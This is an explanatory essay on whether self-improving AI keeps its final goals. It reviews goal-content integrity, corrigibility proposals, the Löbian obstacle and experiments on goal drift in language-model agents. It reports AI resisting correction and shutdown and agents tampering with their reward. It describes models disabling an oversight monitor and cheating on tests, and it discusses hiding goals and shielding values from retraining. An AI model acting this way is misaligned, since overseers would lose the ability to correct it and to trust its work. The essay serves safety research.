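Most of these agents took a shortcut that they had reason to think the user wouldn't want. None misread a request in the way Loosemore found absurd, and few resemble Bensinger's genie, which follows the wording of its code exactly. Step 5 of the classical argument doesn't require literalness if a superintelligence is indifferent to what people want, but then the examples of brooms and wishes no longer support it. The step needs evidence that the system cares about something else strongly enough to sacrifice people for it, and an agent that cheats to finish a task may have no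 goal beyond finishing it.

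## Why would an AI keep its goal while rewriting itself?

An AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself will change enormously in the process. It may rewrite its code, adjust its parameters or build a successor, all of which count as self-modification. The classical argument depends on the AI's final goal staying the same throughout.

Suppose programmers carelessly give an AI the goal of making paperclips, and the goal drifts a little with every rewrite. By the time the AI is powerful, it might want almost anything, and we could no longer predict what it would do from the programmers' mistake. It could still be dangerous, since whatever it wanted would probably take resources. But step 5 infers a catastrophe from the wrong initial goal, and that inference fails if the goal drifts. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that the whole human future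 may depend on which top-level goal people select for a superintelligence, which can only be true if the goal lasts.

Bostrom and Omohundro expected an AI's goal to last as it rewrote itself because the AI would protect that goal. Bostrom later used the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's reason to prevent changes to its own final goals.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described self-modification as both very attractive to an AI and very delicate. A faster algorithm benefits the AI for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals does damage for just as long. He imagined an agent that loves books and then, through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. The agent would be perfectly happy with its new goal. But it still loves books when it decides whether to take the arsonist's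 suggestion, so it has reason to refuse a change that it can foresee would lead it to burn many of them.

In the best-known version of the argument, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagine somebody offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He will probably refuse it, because he can foresee the murders and they are terrible by his present values. This is so even though swallowing the pill harms nobody in itself and he might well be glad afterwards that he had done it.

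Bostrom gave the general form of the argument in 2003. If an agent's top goal is X, and becoming an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, then making that change would be irrational. He compared this to friendship, since someone who hopes to start wanting to hurt you isn't your friend.

The argument applies only to final goals. A paperclip maximiser that planned to mine iron will drop the plan if scrap cars turn out to be cheaper. In 2012, Bostrom added that keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program can copy itself to another machine, so losing one copy may not reduce the number of paperclips made, but a copy that survives with a different goal may stop making them. People tend to think survival is more fundamental because most of us value it for its own sake.

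Early writers saw goal preservation as partly good news, since an AI would have the same reason to keep a good goal as a bad one. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would reliably stay friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that developers wouldn't need to add a separate conscience to restrain it, but they worried about making values permanent, because an AI that had kept the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested a goal that leaves room for learning, such as doing what people would have asked for if they knew everything the AI knows. The goal would stay fixed while the AI's understanding of what the goal required improved.

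Both texts put conditions on the argument. Bostrom's version applies to an AI with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. He doubted that people have such a goal, and thought this was a good reason to build AI that does. A trained model has no final goal written down, so the argument applies only to the extent that the model works as though it had one.

Yudkowsky and colleagues required the AI to predict the results of its self-modifications correctly, and they pictured it making perhaps a million code changes in a row. If each change had only a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the probability that the goal survived all of them would be

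$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes wanting to keep a goal from managing to keep it. An agent will want to keep its goal if it chooses actions by their consequences and understands how its code affects the world. To succeed, it must also be skilled at modifying itself, or cautious enough to leave its code alone until it is.

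### Three agents and a chess game

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for situations where it fails.

In the model, the agent alternates between acting and observing. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and a choice of the utility function it will have from the next step on. To stay unchanged, it chooses the function it already has. The model exaggerates what a real system could do by letting the agent install any utility function at any time. Each utility function scores every step between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

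Write $u_t$ for the agent's utility function at time $t$, and $h_k$ for everything that has happened up to step $k$. The agent can then value its future in three ways:

$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$V_{\text{ignorant}} = E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$V_{\text{realistic}} = E_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

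The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two agents use their current one. The two kinds of expectation $E$ differ in how the agent predicts its own later actions. Under $E_{\text{same}}$, it assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, however it modifies itself, while under $E_{\text{changed}}$ it accounts for how a different utility function will change its actions.

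Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets rewards for winning. Because of a bug in the program, typing a certain command instead of a move will make the agent's utility function return 1 forever, however the game goes.

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for it, because no future can beat a score of 1 at every step. Afterwards, it no longer cares about chess. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive and keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. But it might equally not mind being switched off.

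The ignorant agent doesn't care whether it types the command, because it expects to go on playing good chess afterward. It could therefore ruin itself by accident. Designers can easily build an agent like this if they treat it as separate from the world and forget that its actions can affect its own workings.

The realistic agent foresees that its later self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. That outcome is worse by its present utility function, so it does not use the command. It may still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its calculations. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself it creates will also act optimally by the original utility function.

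Omohundro's argument therefore works for an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. An agent that doesn't do both may lose its goal. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they defined these agents as maximising the original utility while accounting for self-modification. The failures of the other two types of agent are more informative, because they show that an agent can be an excellent maximiser and still lose its goal.

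An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered an agent that changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that restriction, so their result holds even if the agent chooses at random between options it rates equally.

### The same choice with paperclips

Suppose an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips can switch to a utility function that gives 1,000 whatever happens. If it keeps its present function, it expects to make 90 paperclips. If it switches, it will have no reason to keep running the factory, and only the 10 paperclips already on the production line will be made.

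| Agent | Value it expects from keeping its goal | Value it expects from switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 90 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 90 | 90 | Either |
| Realistic | 90 | 10 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent compares 90 points from its old function with 1,000 from its new one, as if they were the same currency. The ignorant agent makes a factual mistake, because it would really get 10 paperclips after switching. Only the realistic agent counts paperclips in both cases and gets the numbers right. (Scores in the formal model can't exceed 1 per step, but dividing all of these by the same large number wouldn't change any of the choices.)

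Everitt and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning tends to produce the hedonistic kind of agent. That follows if the agent's goal is to get the highest possible score at every step. But as Turner argued, a system trained with rewards need not pursue reward, so the warning may not hold for a trained model.

Even a realistic agent can tamper with the information that goes into its utility function, like the machine that points its camera at photographs of paperclips. The theorem shows only that the agent won't replace the function itself. Omohundro had discussed a robot with an internal register that counts the chess games it has won. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can add to the register without playing. He thought the solution was to define the goal in terms of games actually played and won.

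### When changing the goal serves the goal

A realistic agent does not value its utility function as an end in itself. An agent that wants paperclips would switch to another goal if doing so would lead to more paperclips. In 2012, Bostrom listed four factors that can give an agent a reason to change its final goals.

Social signalling can give an agent a reason to change its goals if others can see them. Suppose a supplier will deliver a large load of wire on credit only to a customer that is certain to pay. The supplier can read a paperclip maximiser's code and see that it would default as soon as defaulting led to more paperclips. So the maximiser makes keeping its agreements a final goal, gets the wire and ends up with 120 paperclips instead of 90. Omohundro described a harsher version, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent could add a desire for revenge to its utility function,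 even revenge at great harm to itself, and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

Other people may also have preferences about the agent's goals. A factory owner might leave her factory to the machine only if it really comes to love her dogs. She wants someone to love the dogs, whereas the supplier was using the machine's goals to predict whether it would pay its bills.

An agent can have preferences about its own goals too. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion, so it has to change in order to succeed. People do something similar when they decide to have a child. They may not like children much at the time, but they expect to come to love their child for its own sake, and they may want that change in themselves.

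The last factor is storage. An agent can save resources by deleting part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter. For example, a small probe traveling to a lifeless star might delete a long passage about how to treat whales. Omohundro mentioned this exception too, but thought it unlikely to come up.

These cases don't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions exclude them. In the model, nothing the agent observes can depend on how it has modified itself, so no supplier can react to its code. Its utility can't depend on its modifications either, so it can't value becoming compassionate. The model also assumes that a utility function takes up no memory.

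The first two exceptions could matter for safety. Developers who could read an AI's goals while it was still weak would be in the supplier's position. They could refuse to run a paperclip maximiser, and if it couldn't fool them, actually adopting a kinder goal might be its best option. It would also have a reason to hide a mechanism that would restore the old goal later. But this all depends on reading goals reliably, which nobody can yet do with a trained model.

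### Can designers remove the reason to resist?

Everitt and colleagues listed resistance to correction as a drawback of their realistic agent. If its makers want to correct a mistake in its utility function, the agent will try to stop them. If they designed it to learn its utility function gradually, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it has no incentive to avoid such corrections.

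Thornley's proposal to leave a gap in the agent's preferences is one attempt at this. Another is the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017. In that model, the AI wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, so it treats a request to shut down as evidence that shutting down is best. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that this works only if the AI is already trying to satisfy human preferences, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Hudson's own method is meant to work for nearly any goal.

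Simpler methods can backfire, as Hudson shows with an agent that has to reach a target on a grid. The shortest route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button off to one side disables the requests. By default, the agent takes the shortest route and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusals, it first detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down on request, it keeps stepping back onto the tile until a request comes.

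Hudson's solution starts, oddly, by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost. Pressing the button is then a waste of time. The agent also becomes myopic, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its current action, and it gets that reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out. In situation $s$, the reward for action $a$ is

$$R(s,a,i) = Q(s,a,\text{refuse}) + \delta i$$

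Here $i$ is 1 if the agent is willing to accept updates during the action and 0 if it isn't. $Q$ is the total score expected under the original goal if the agent takes the action and refuses updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them. The agent gets credit for the score it would have expected from refusing, whether or not it refuses.

With some made-up scores and a bonus of 1, the choices on the grid look like this:

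| Plan | Score under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept updates | 3 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 8 | 9 |

The best plan is now to go straight to the target and accept a shutdown if one comes. The agent has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it earns the bonus by being willing to accept one, even if no request ever arrives. It still considers long-term results, since $Q$ includes them. But it receives credit for those results before it acts, so it gains nothing by making sure it will be around to produce them.

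Hudson trained small networks on a version of this grid where the tile requested a shutdown 90% of the time. Those with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, and none of the four alternative training methods got above 10%. In another experiment, three language models had to write programs for tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor threatened to shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When prompted with the ordinary goal of passing the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They cheated on about nine tasks in ten with either goal, so the transformation made them accept oversight but did not reduce cheating. This experiment also tested only prompts, and a model that follows a goal in its instructions might not acquire that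 goal in training.

The proof assumes an agent that optimises exactly the goal Hudson constructs. Developers can use that goal as the reward in training, but they can't be sure the model will come to pursue it. Hudson argues that the training would encourage corrigible behaviour anyway, because it would always reward accepting an update more than refusing it. That is plausible as long as the model's predictions of $Q$ are reasonably good.

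Hudson also assumes that the original goal does not concern which goals the agent has, which excludes Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate. The proof that the transformation does not reduce performance before someone requests an update also requires that the same action have the same results whatever the agent's goals are. This again rules out a supplier who reads the code. Hudson thinks the corrigible agent would probably benefit if this assumption failed, because people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

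The designers must choose the channels for correction in advance, and the agent may resist correction through any others. Blocking the chosen channels must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If a button that blocked them lay directly on the agent's route and took no time to press, the agent would have no reason to avoid pressing it.

A corrigible agent is of little use if it builds a more capable one that isn't corrigible. Hudson extends the method by penalising every action that would create such an agent, but the proof assumes that the designers know which actions those are. For an AI that rewrites itself, this is the hardest assumption to meet. For now, Hudson suggests penalising any action that trains a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible, but a superintelligence could presumably find ways to build a successor that its designers hadn't thought of.

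## When would an intelligent agent change or lose its final goals?

An agent may be unable to keep its final goal even if it wants to, may have no rational need to keep it, or may think about it and come to prefer another. These are separate objections to the argument for goal preservation, and some are much stronger than others.

### Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and never acts until it has proved, in a formal system of logic $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using $T$, but finds proofs much faster. The AI can't check the successor's decisions in advance, because the successor will find proofs that the AI hasn't found. So the AI needs to know that whenever $T$ proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

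In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that the AI can't establish this within $T$. The difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The theorem is

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself about a statement except when it already knows the answer. If the plant's system could prove that all its safety proofs were correct, it would also prove that every action was safe, including venting chlorine into the control room.

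The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".

1. If $T$ proved $\psi$, it would also prove that it had proved $\psi$, and from those two facts it would prove $\varphi$. $T$ can work this out for itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
2. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so it also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
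3. That is just $\psi$. $T$ has now proved $\psi$, so it also proves $\Box\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows.

The AI could add an axiom to its own system stating that $T$ is sound, and then approve a successor that uses plain $T$. But that successor could only approve one with an even weaker system, so the logic would get weaker with each generation.

An AI that rewrites its own code has the same problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such a machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound. The paper suggests, as one remedy, letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting part of its code off limits.

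Researchers later found other ways around the obstacle. An agent "tiles" when it can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, and so on. Benja Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that some agents that rely on proofs can tile if they can prove a few helpful facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes one type of environment where this works. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and offers two that avoid it.

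The most influential approach uses probabilities instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as the calculation goes on. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market where no trader with a reasonably fast program can win unlimited money from a limited stake. A logical inductor comes to trust its future self, in the sense that if it learns it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives it a probability of at least about 90%. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of trust, because the theorem concerns proof.

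But a logical inductor only forms beliefs, and an agent also has to choose what to build. How to make that choice was still unsolved in late 2024, when *Seeking Collaborators* asked for help with research on tiling. One reader suggested the easier target of keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the level below it become more powerful.

The obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, but an agent may not need certainty. Engineers build aircraft without proving that their own reasoning is sound, and an AI could likewise test its successor and accept a small risk.

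For a trained model, the practical difficulty is more serious than the logical one. Its goal isn't written down anywhere, so if it wanted to train a more capable successor with the same goal, it would face the same problem its developers did. It might learn to build powerful AI before it learned to pass on its goal.

### What if the goal refers to something that doesn't exist?

An agent can also lose its goal by learning more about the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, as classical physics describes them. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's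 ontology is its model of what the world contains.

The obvious solution is to translate the old goal into the new model. De Blanc tried this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the translation that let each model best predict the other's movements and observations. If $\phi(r \mid s)$ is the probability that new square $s$ corresponds to old square $r$, the new utility function is

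$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(r)$$

The table uses de Blanc's best translation, rounded. The last column applies it to a different goal, which he didn't test.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
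| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope. But an agent that wanted to stand on the second square now gets half credit for standing in the middle, and it's hard to say whether that matches its original goal.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models. Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. He found this unsatisfactory because people care about the outside world and because the agent might manipulate its inputs.

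Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might translate its goal into a new ontology, meaning a new account of what the world contains. This works if one translation is clearly the most faithful. If several are equally faithful, wanting to preserve the goal gives the agent no reason to choose one over another. The goal of making paperclips would probably survive a revolution in physics, since a bent wire holds paper whatever wire is made of. A goal about people's happiness seems more vulnerable, because a better science of the mind might replace the concepts of a person and of happiness. A change of ontology may therefore threaten good goals more than silly ones like making paperclips.

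### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent needn't try to keep its goal. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality.

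One example in the debate is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she didn't fail to act on her goal then. By Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so refusing the cake doesn't frustrate any goal of hers. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

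In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational, and doesn't predict that an AI would abandon it.

The best reply, from another participant in that discussion, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. On the first day she wants a blue wall and knows that pressing the button is a necessary means to it. If she doesn't press it, she is therefore irrational at that moment, whatever she wants the next day.

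Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection and answer that an agent is allowed to set itself up to fail at a goal that it won't have when the failure happens. But that principle excuses too much. A dying man might want his daughter to inherit his house but not bother to sign his will. When the house goes to someone else, he is dead and no longer has any goals, yet he plainly neglected the means to something he wanted.

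The reply depends on what kind of goal the agent has. Ronya has a reason on Monday to keep her goal if she wants there to be as few refused slices as possible, but she loses nothing by dropping it if it is only a rule for what to do when cake appears. Southan accepts that people may well build AIs that judge the whole future by their present goals, but he points out that this is an extra assumption about the AI. Bostrom partly made that assumption explicit, since his argument for self-preservation begins with a goal that "extends some way into the future".

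### Could an AI reason its way to a better goal?

If nobody can write out a complicated goal in full, an AI has to learn it, but Petersen sees a puzzle in how it could. An AI can learn that mining ore is a good instrumental goal because ore leads to paperclips, but it has no further goal to check a final goal against. If the AI has a reason to change its final goal, the source of that reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary.

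Petersen argues that people work out what they really want by making their aims, beliefs and plans fit together. An AI that was still working out what counts as a paperclip could do the same. It would want its plans to fit with the aims of its future versions, which might otherwise undo them, and with the aims of the predecessors that gave it the task. Those predecessors include its human designers, who wanted paperclips that hold paper. The designers' aims are connected to other people's, with no sharp line between them. Petersen thinks an AI that tried to fit all these aims together would be reasoning ethically.

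The weak step in Petersen's argument is the move from successors to predecessors. An AI has reason to care what its successors want because they will affect whether its goal succeeds. While it is unsure what its goal is, its designers' wishes are good evidence of that goal, but coherence alone doesn't require it to adopt them. Petersen also admits that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

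Petersen describes an AI completing an unfinished goal, but the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that a general AI may well change even a finished final goal as it comes to understand the world better. He thinks the usual argument against this relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that people who accept the usual argument infer that developers must work out how to specify friendliness in a utility function, but if Totschnig is right, even a perfect specification might not last.

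A better understanding might change what an agent wants if moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover, is true. *Superintelligence 9* sets out the argument that a more intelligent being would presumably know more of these facts, and that if knowing them motivates whoever knows them, a superintelligence would act morally. Bostrom replies that an AI could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty allows moral facts to motivate it. A paperclip maximiser that expected studying ethics to change its goal would also have a reason to avoid studying it, just as Gandhi has a reason to refuse the pill.

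In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) considered four challenges: moral realism, goals that refer to themselves, Max Tegmark's argument from physics, and the messiness of human motivation. He found them "far from conclusive", but thought they justified some caution about the theory's predictions. That seems right for moral realism, since the challenge works only if moral facts exist and would motivate a mind very unlike ours.

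### What human value change shows

People are the only highly intelligent agents whose values we have been able to study for long, and their values do change. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child. He suggests that they may want to become someone who loves a child for its own sake, or that they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which require the same change in values. He adds that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

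Both of Bostrom's readings explain the change by finding an earlier goal that it served. That is plausible for many parents, but one could invent such a goal for nearly any change. Neither reading fits a man who never wanted children, becomes a father by accident and loves his daughter anyway. His case shows that values can change even when the change serves no earlier goal. He might well have refused a pill with the same effect, though, so the case doesn't show that he would have chosen the change.

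*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that an agent has several competing values, and that the dominant one can change with the situation. For example, the crack of a twig may mean that an enemy is near, and fear then becomes dominant. This is a good objection to the idea of an agent with one overriding goal, but it isn't an example of losing a goal, because an animal that stops grazing to run away still wants to eat.

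People also have little ability to inspect or edit their own values. A self-modifying AI might have much more, so the way human values drift is weak evidence of what it would do. It is better evidence about an AI that can't inspect its own goals, which may be true of trained models.

### Does drift help or harm the classical argument?

Goal drift breaks the link between the programmers' mistake and what a superintelligence eventually wants. It also weakens step 4. A paperclip maximiser that expects to lose interest in paperclips next year gains little from a factory that takes ten years to build, unless it can stop the change. An agent that doesn't mind losing its goal also has less reason to resist correction.

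But drift also undermines Bostrom's early hope that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. Suppose a benign AI has a 1% chance each year of becoming dangerous. The number is made up, but over a century the chance that this happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A dangerous AI might drift back to being benign, but that would not help if it had already killed everyone. Developers would therefore have to keep checking an AI that started out with good goals and remain able to correct it.

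How bad goal drift would be depends on its cause. Reflection of the kind Petersen describes could improve an AI's goals, while competition between AIs might favour those that care most about gaining resources. Drift could also stop if an AI happened to acquire a goal that it was both able and motivated to protect. The classical argument would then apply to that AI, even though nobody had chosen its goal.

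## Do today's AI systems hold on to their goals?

The argument for goal preservation concerns an agent that could change its final goal but declines because it foresees what the change would do. No current model clearly fits that description. A model has a goal that somebody writes in its prompt, plus the dispositions it acquired in training. A prompted goal is more like a work assignment than a final goal, and a model that abandons one may just be following a disposition it already had. Trained dispositions are closer to final goals, but a model normally can't control whether its developers train them away.

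Arbital distinguishes between wanting to keep a goal and managing to keep it. Experiments that give a model a goal in its prompt mostly test whether it manages to keep that goal. To learn whether it wants to, researchers have to propose changing the goal and see how the model responds.

### Trading stocks under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, an instruction that comes before other messages, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks that served one goal didn't serve the other. Each round represented a quarter, and messages in the agent's inbox pressured it to change its goal without ever ordering it to. Investors complained about the fund's direction, news articles described more successful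 competitors, and further articles praised the agent once it began to yield to the pressure.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits as a means to its environmental goal. It then had to notice that it had reached its profit target, sell the polluting stocks and go back to cutting emissions. This tests whether an agent will mistake an instrumental goal for its real one.

The main drift score is

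$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{calm}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, first in a calm run and then in the test. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. A second score measures how many of the old stocks the agent fails to sell after the switch.

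When the prompt only stated the goal, agents with the emissions goal had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37, and those with the profit goal had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding a sentence saying that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift considerably. In the harder version, GPT-4o mini drifted badly after just 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 quarters of pursuing profits, but it was occasionally slow to sell.

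Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents with the profit goal drifted more because the models preferred the environmental goal or because the emails promoting it happened to be more persuasive. They noticed, though, that messages caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm, which developers train models to care about. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also lists a model's own values among the likely causes of drift in programming tasks. So a model may drift from a goal in its prompt because it still holds the values it was trained to have.

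### Copying the record

Another likely cause is imitation. A language model is first trained to predict text, and after 30 quarters in which the agent bought one kind of stock, another such purchase is the obvious continuation. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased as more of these strings accumulated. They consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results weren't statistically significant.

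Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found better evidence. They ran the stock simulation on newer models and scored the portfolio as it stood in each quarter, so that an agent could get back to zero by correcting itself:

$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{G_t - W_t}{T_t}$$

Here $G_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $W_t$ is the money in the wrong stocks, and $T_t$ is the total. An even split gives a score of 0.5. Over 30 quarters of pressure, the scores of every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero.

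Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over for another ten quarters after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30. In a separate test, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. The reasoning versions in the table work through a problem in writing before they act.

| Model | After taking over the drifting record | After a change of goal in the prompt |
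|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the assigned goal | Switch at once |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but struggles to follow it | Switches at once |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but struggles to follow it | Usually switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Copies the drift | Switches at once |
| Qwen3-235B | Copies the drift | Keeps pursuing the old goal |

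Some of the apparent drift came from confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly required the agent's existing holdings to serve the goal too.

Inherited drift was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models stuck to the insurance rule. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted here, so a low drift score shows obedience to the prompt, which isn't always the same as good values.

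The last column of the table matters most for the classical argument. The GPT models resisted drift best, but they dropped their goal as soon as somebody edited the prompt. An agent with goal-content integrity would have had a reason to object to the edit. Qwen3-235B kept its old goal, but it also copied GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, so it was probably just continuing the behavior in the record.

Newer models drift less from their goals, so it would be unwise to count on a superintelligence forgetting its instructions. But these tests were fairly simple, with two possible goals and usually an obvious right answer. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still treats drift in long tasks as an open problem, because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. Agents with lasting memory are even harder to test because, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out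 in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, the agent being tested is not the same from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

### Do trained values survive more training?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave small models a political leaning and then tried to remove it. They trained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions, using different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican answers. The most one-sided versions favored one party almost every time. They then trained each version further on a new mixture.

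The result depended on the training method. When the model learned by imitating example answers, a roughly even mixture removed the leaning from all eleven versions. When it learned to prefer one answer from each pair it was shown, an even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could restore the balance for certain versions.

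This may be because reinforcement learning strengthens only answers that earn more reward than the model's other answers. If the model gives the Democratic answer every time, all its attempts earn the same reward and there is nothing to strengthen. The leaning would then survive even if the model had no goal of keeping it. A model that understood this could deliberately protect a value by never producing the behaviour its trainers hoped to reward. In some experiments, models did act to stop training from changing their values, but most of the models tested did not.

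Whether a value lasts also depends on the subject of later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion for animals, which researchers had instilled in a model midway through its training, survived later training on coding but faded under training on helpfulness. This result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the leading models are far larger. However, emergent misalignment shows that a little narrow training can also broadly change the behavior of a much larger model. In both cases, how long a model's values last seems to depend mainly on what developers do next, rather than on any effort by the model to protect them.

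### What models say about being changed

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) asked five open-weight models to imagine that they had developed a more capable successor. The models could have the successor follow the human operator, make it a continuation of themselves, or have it take orders from them. They chose the operator 96% of the time.

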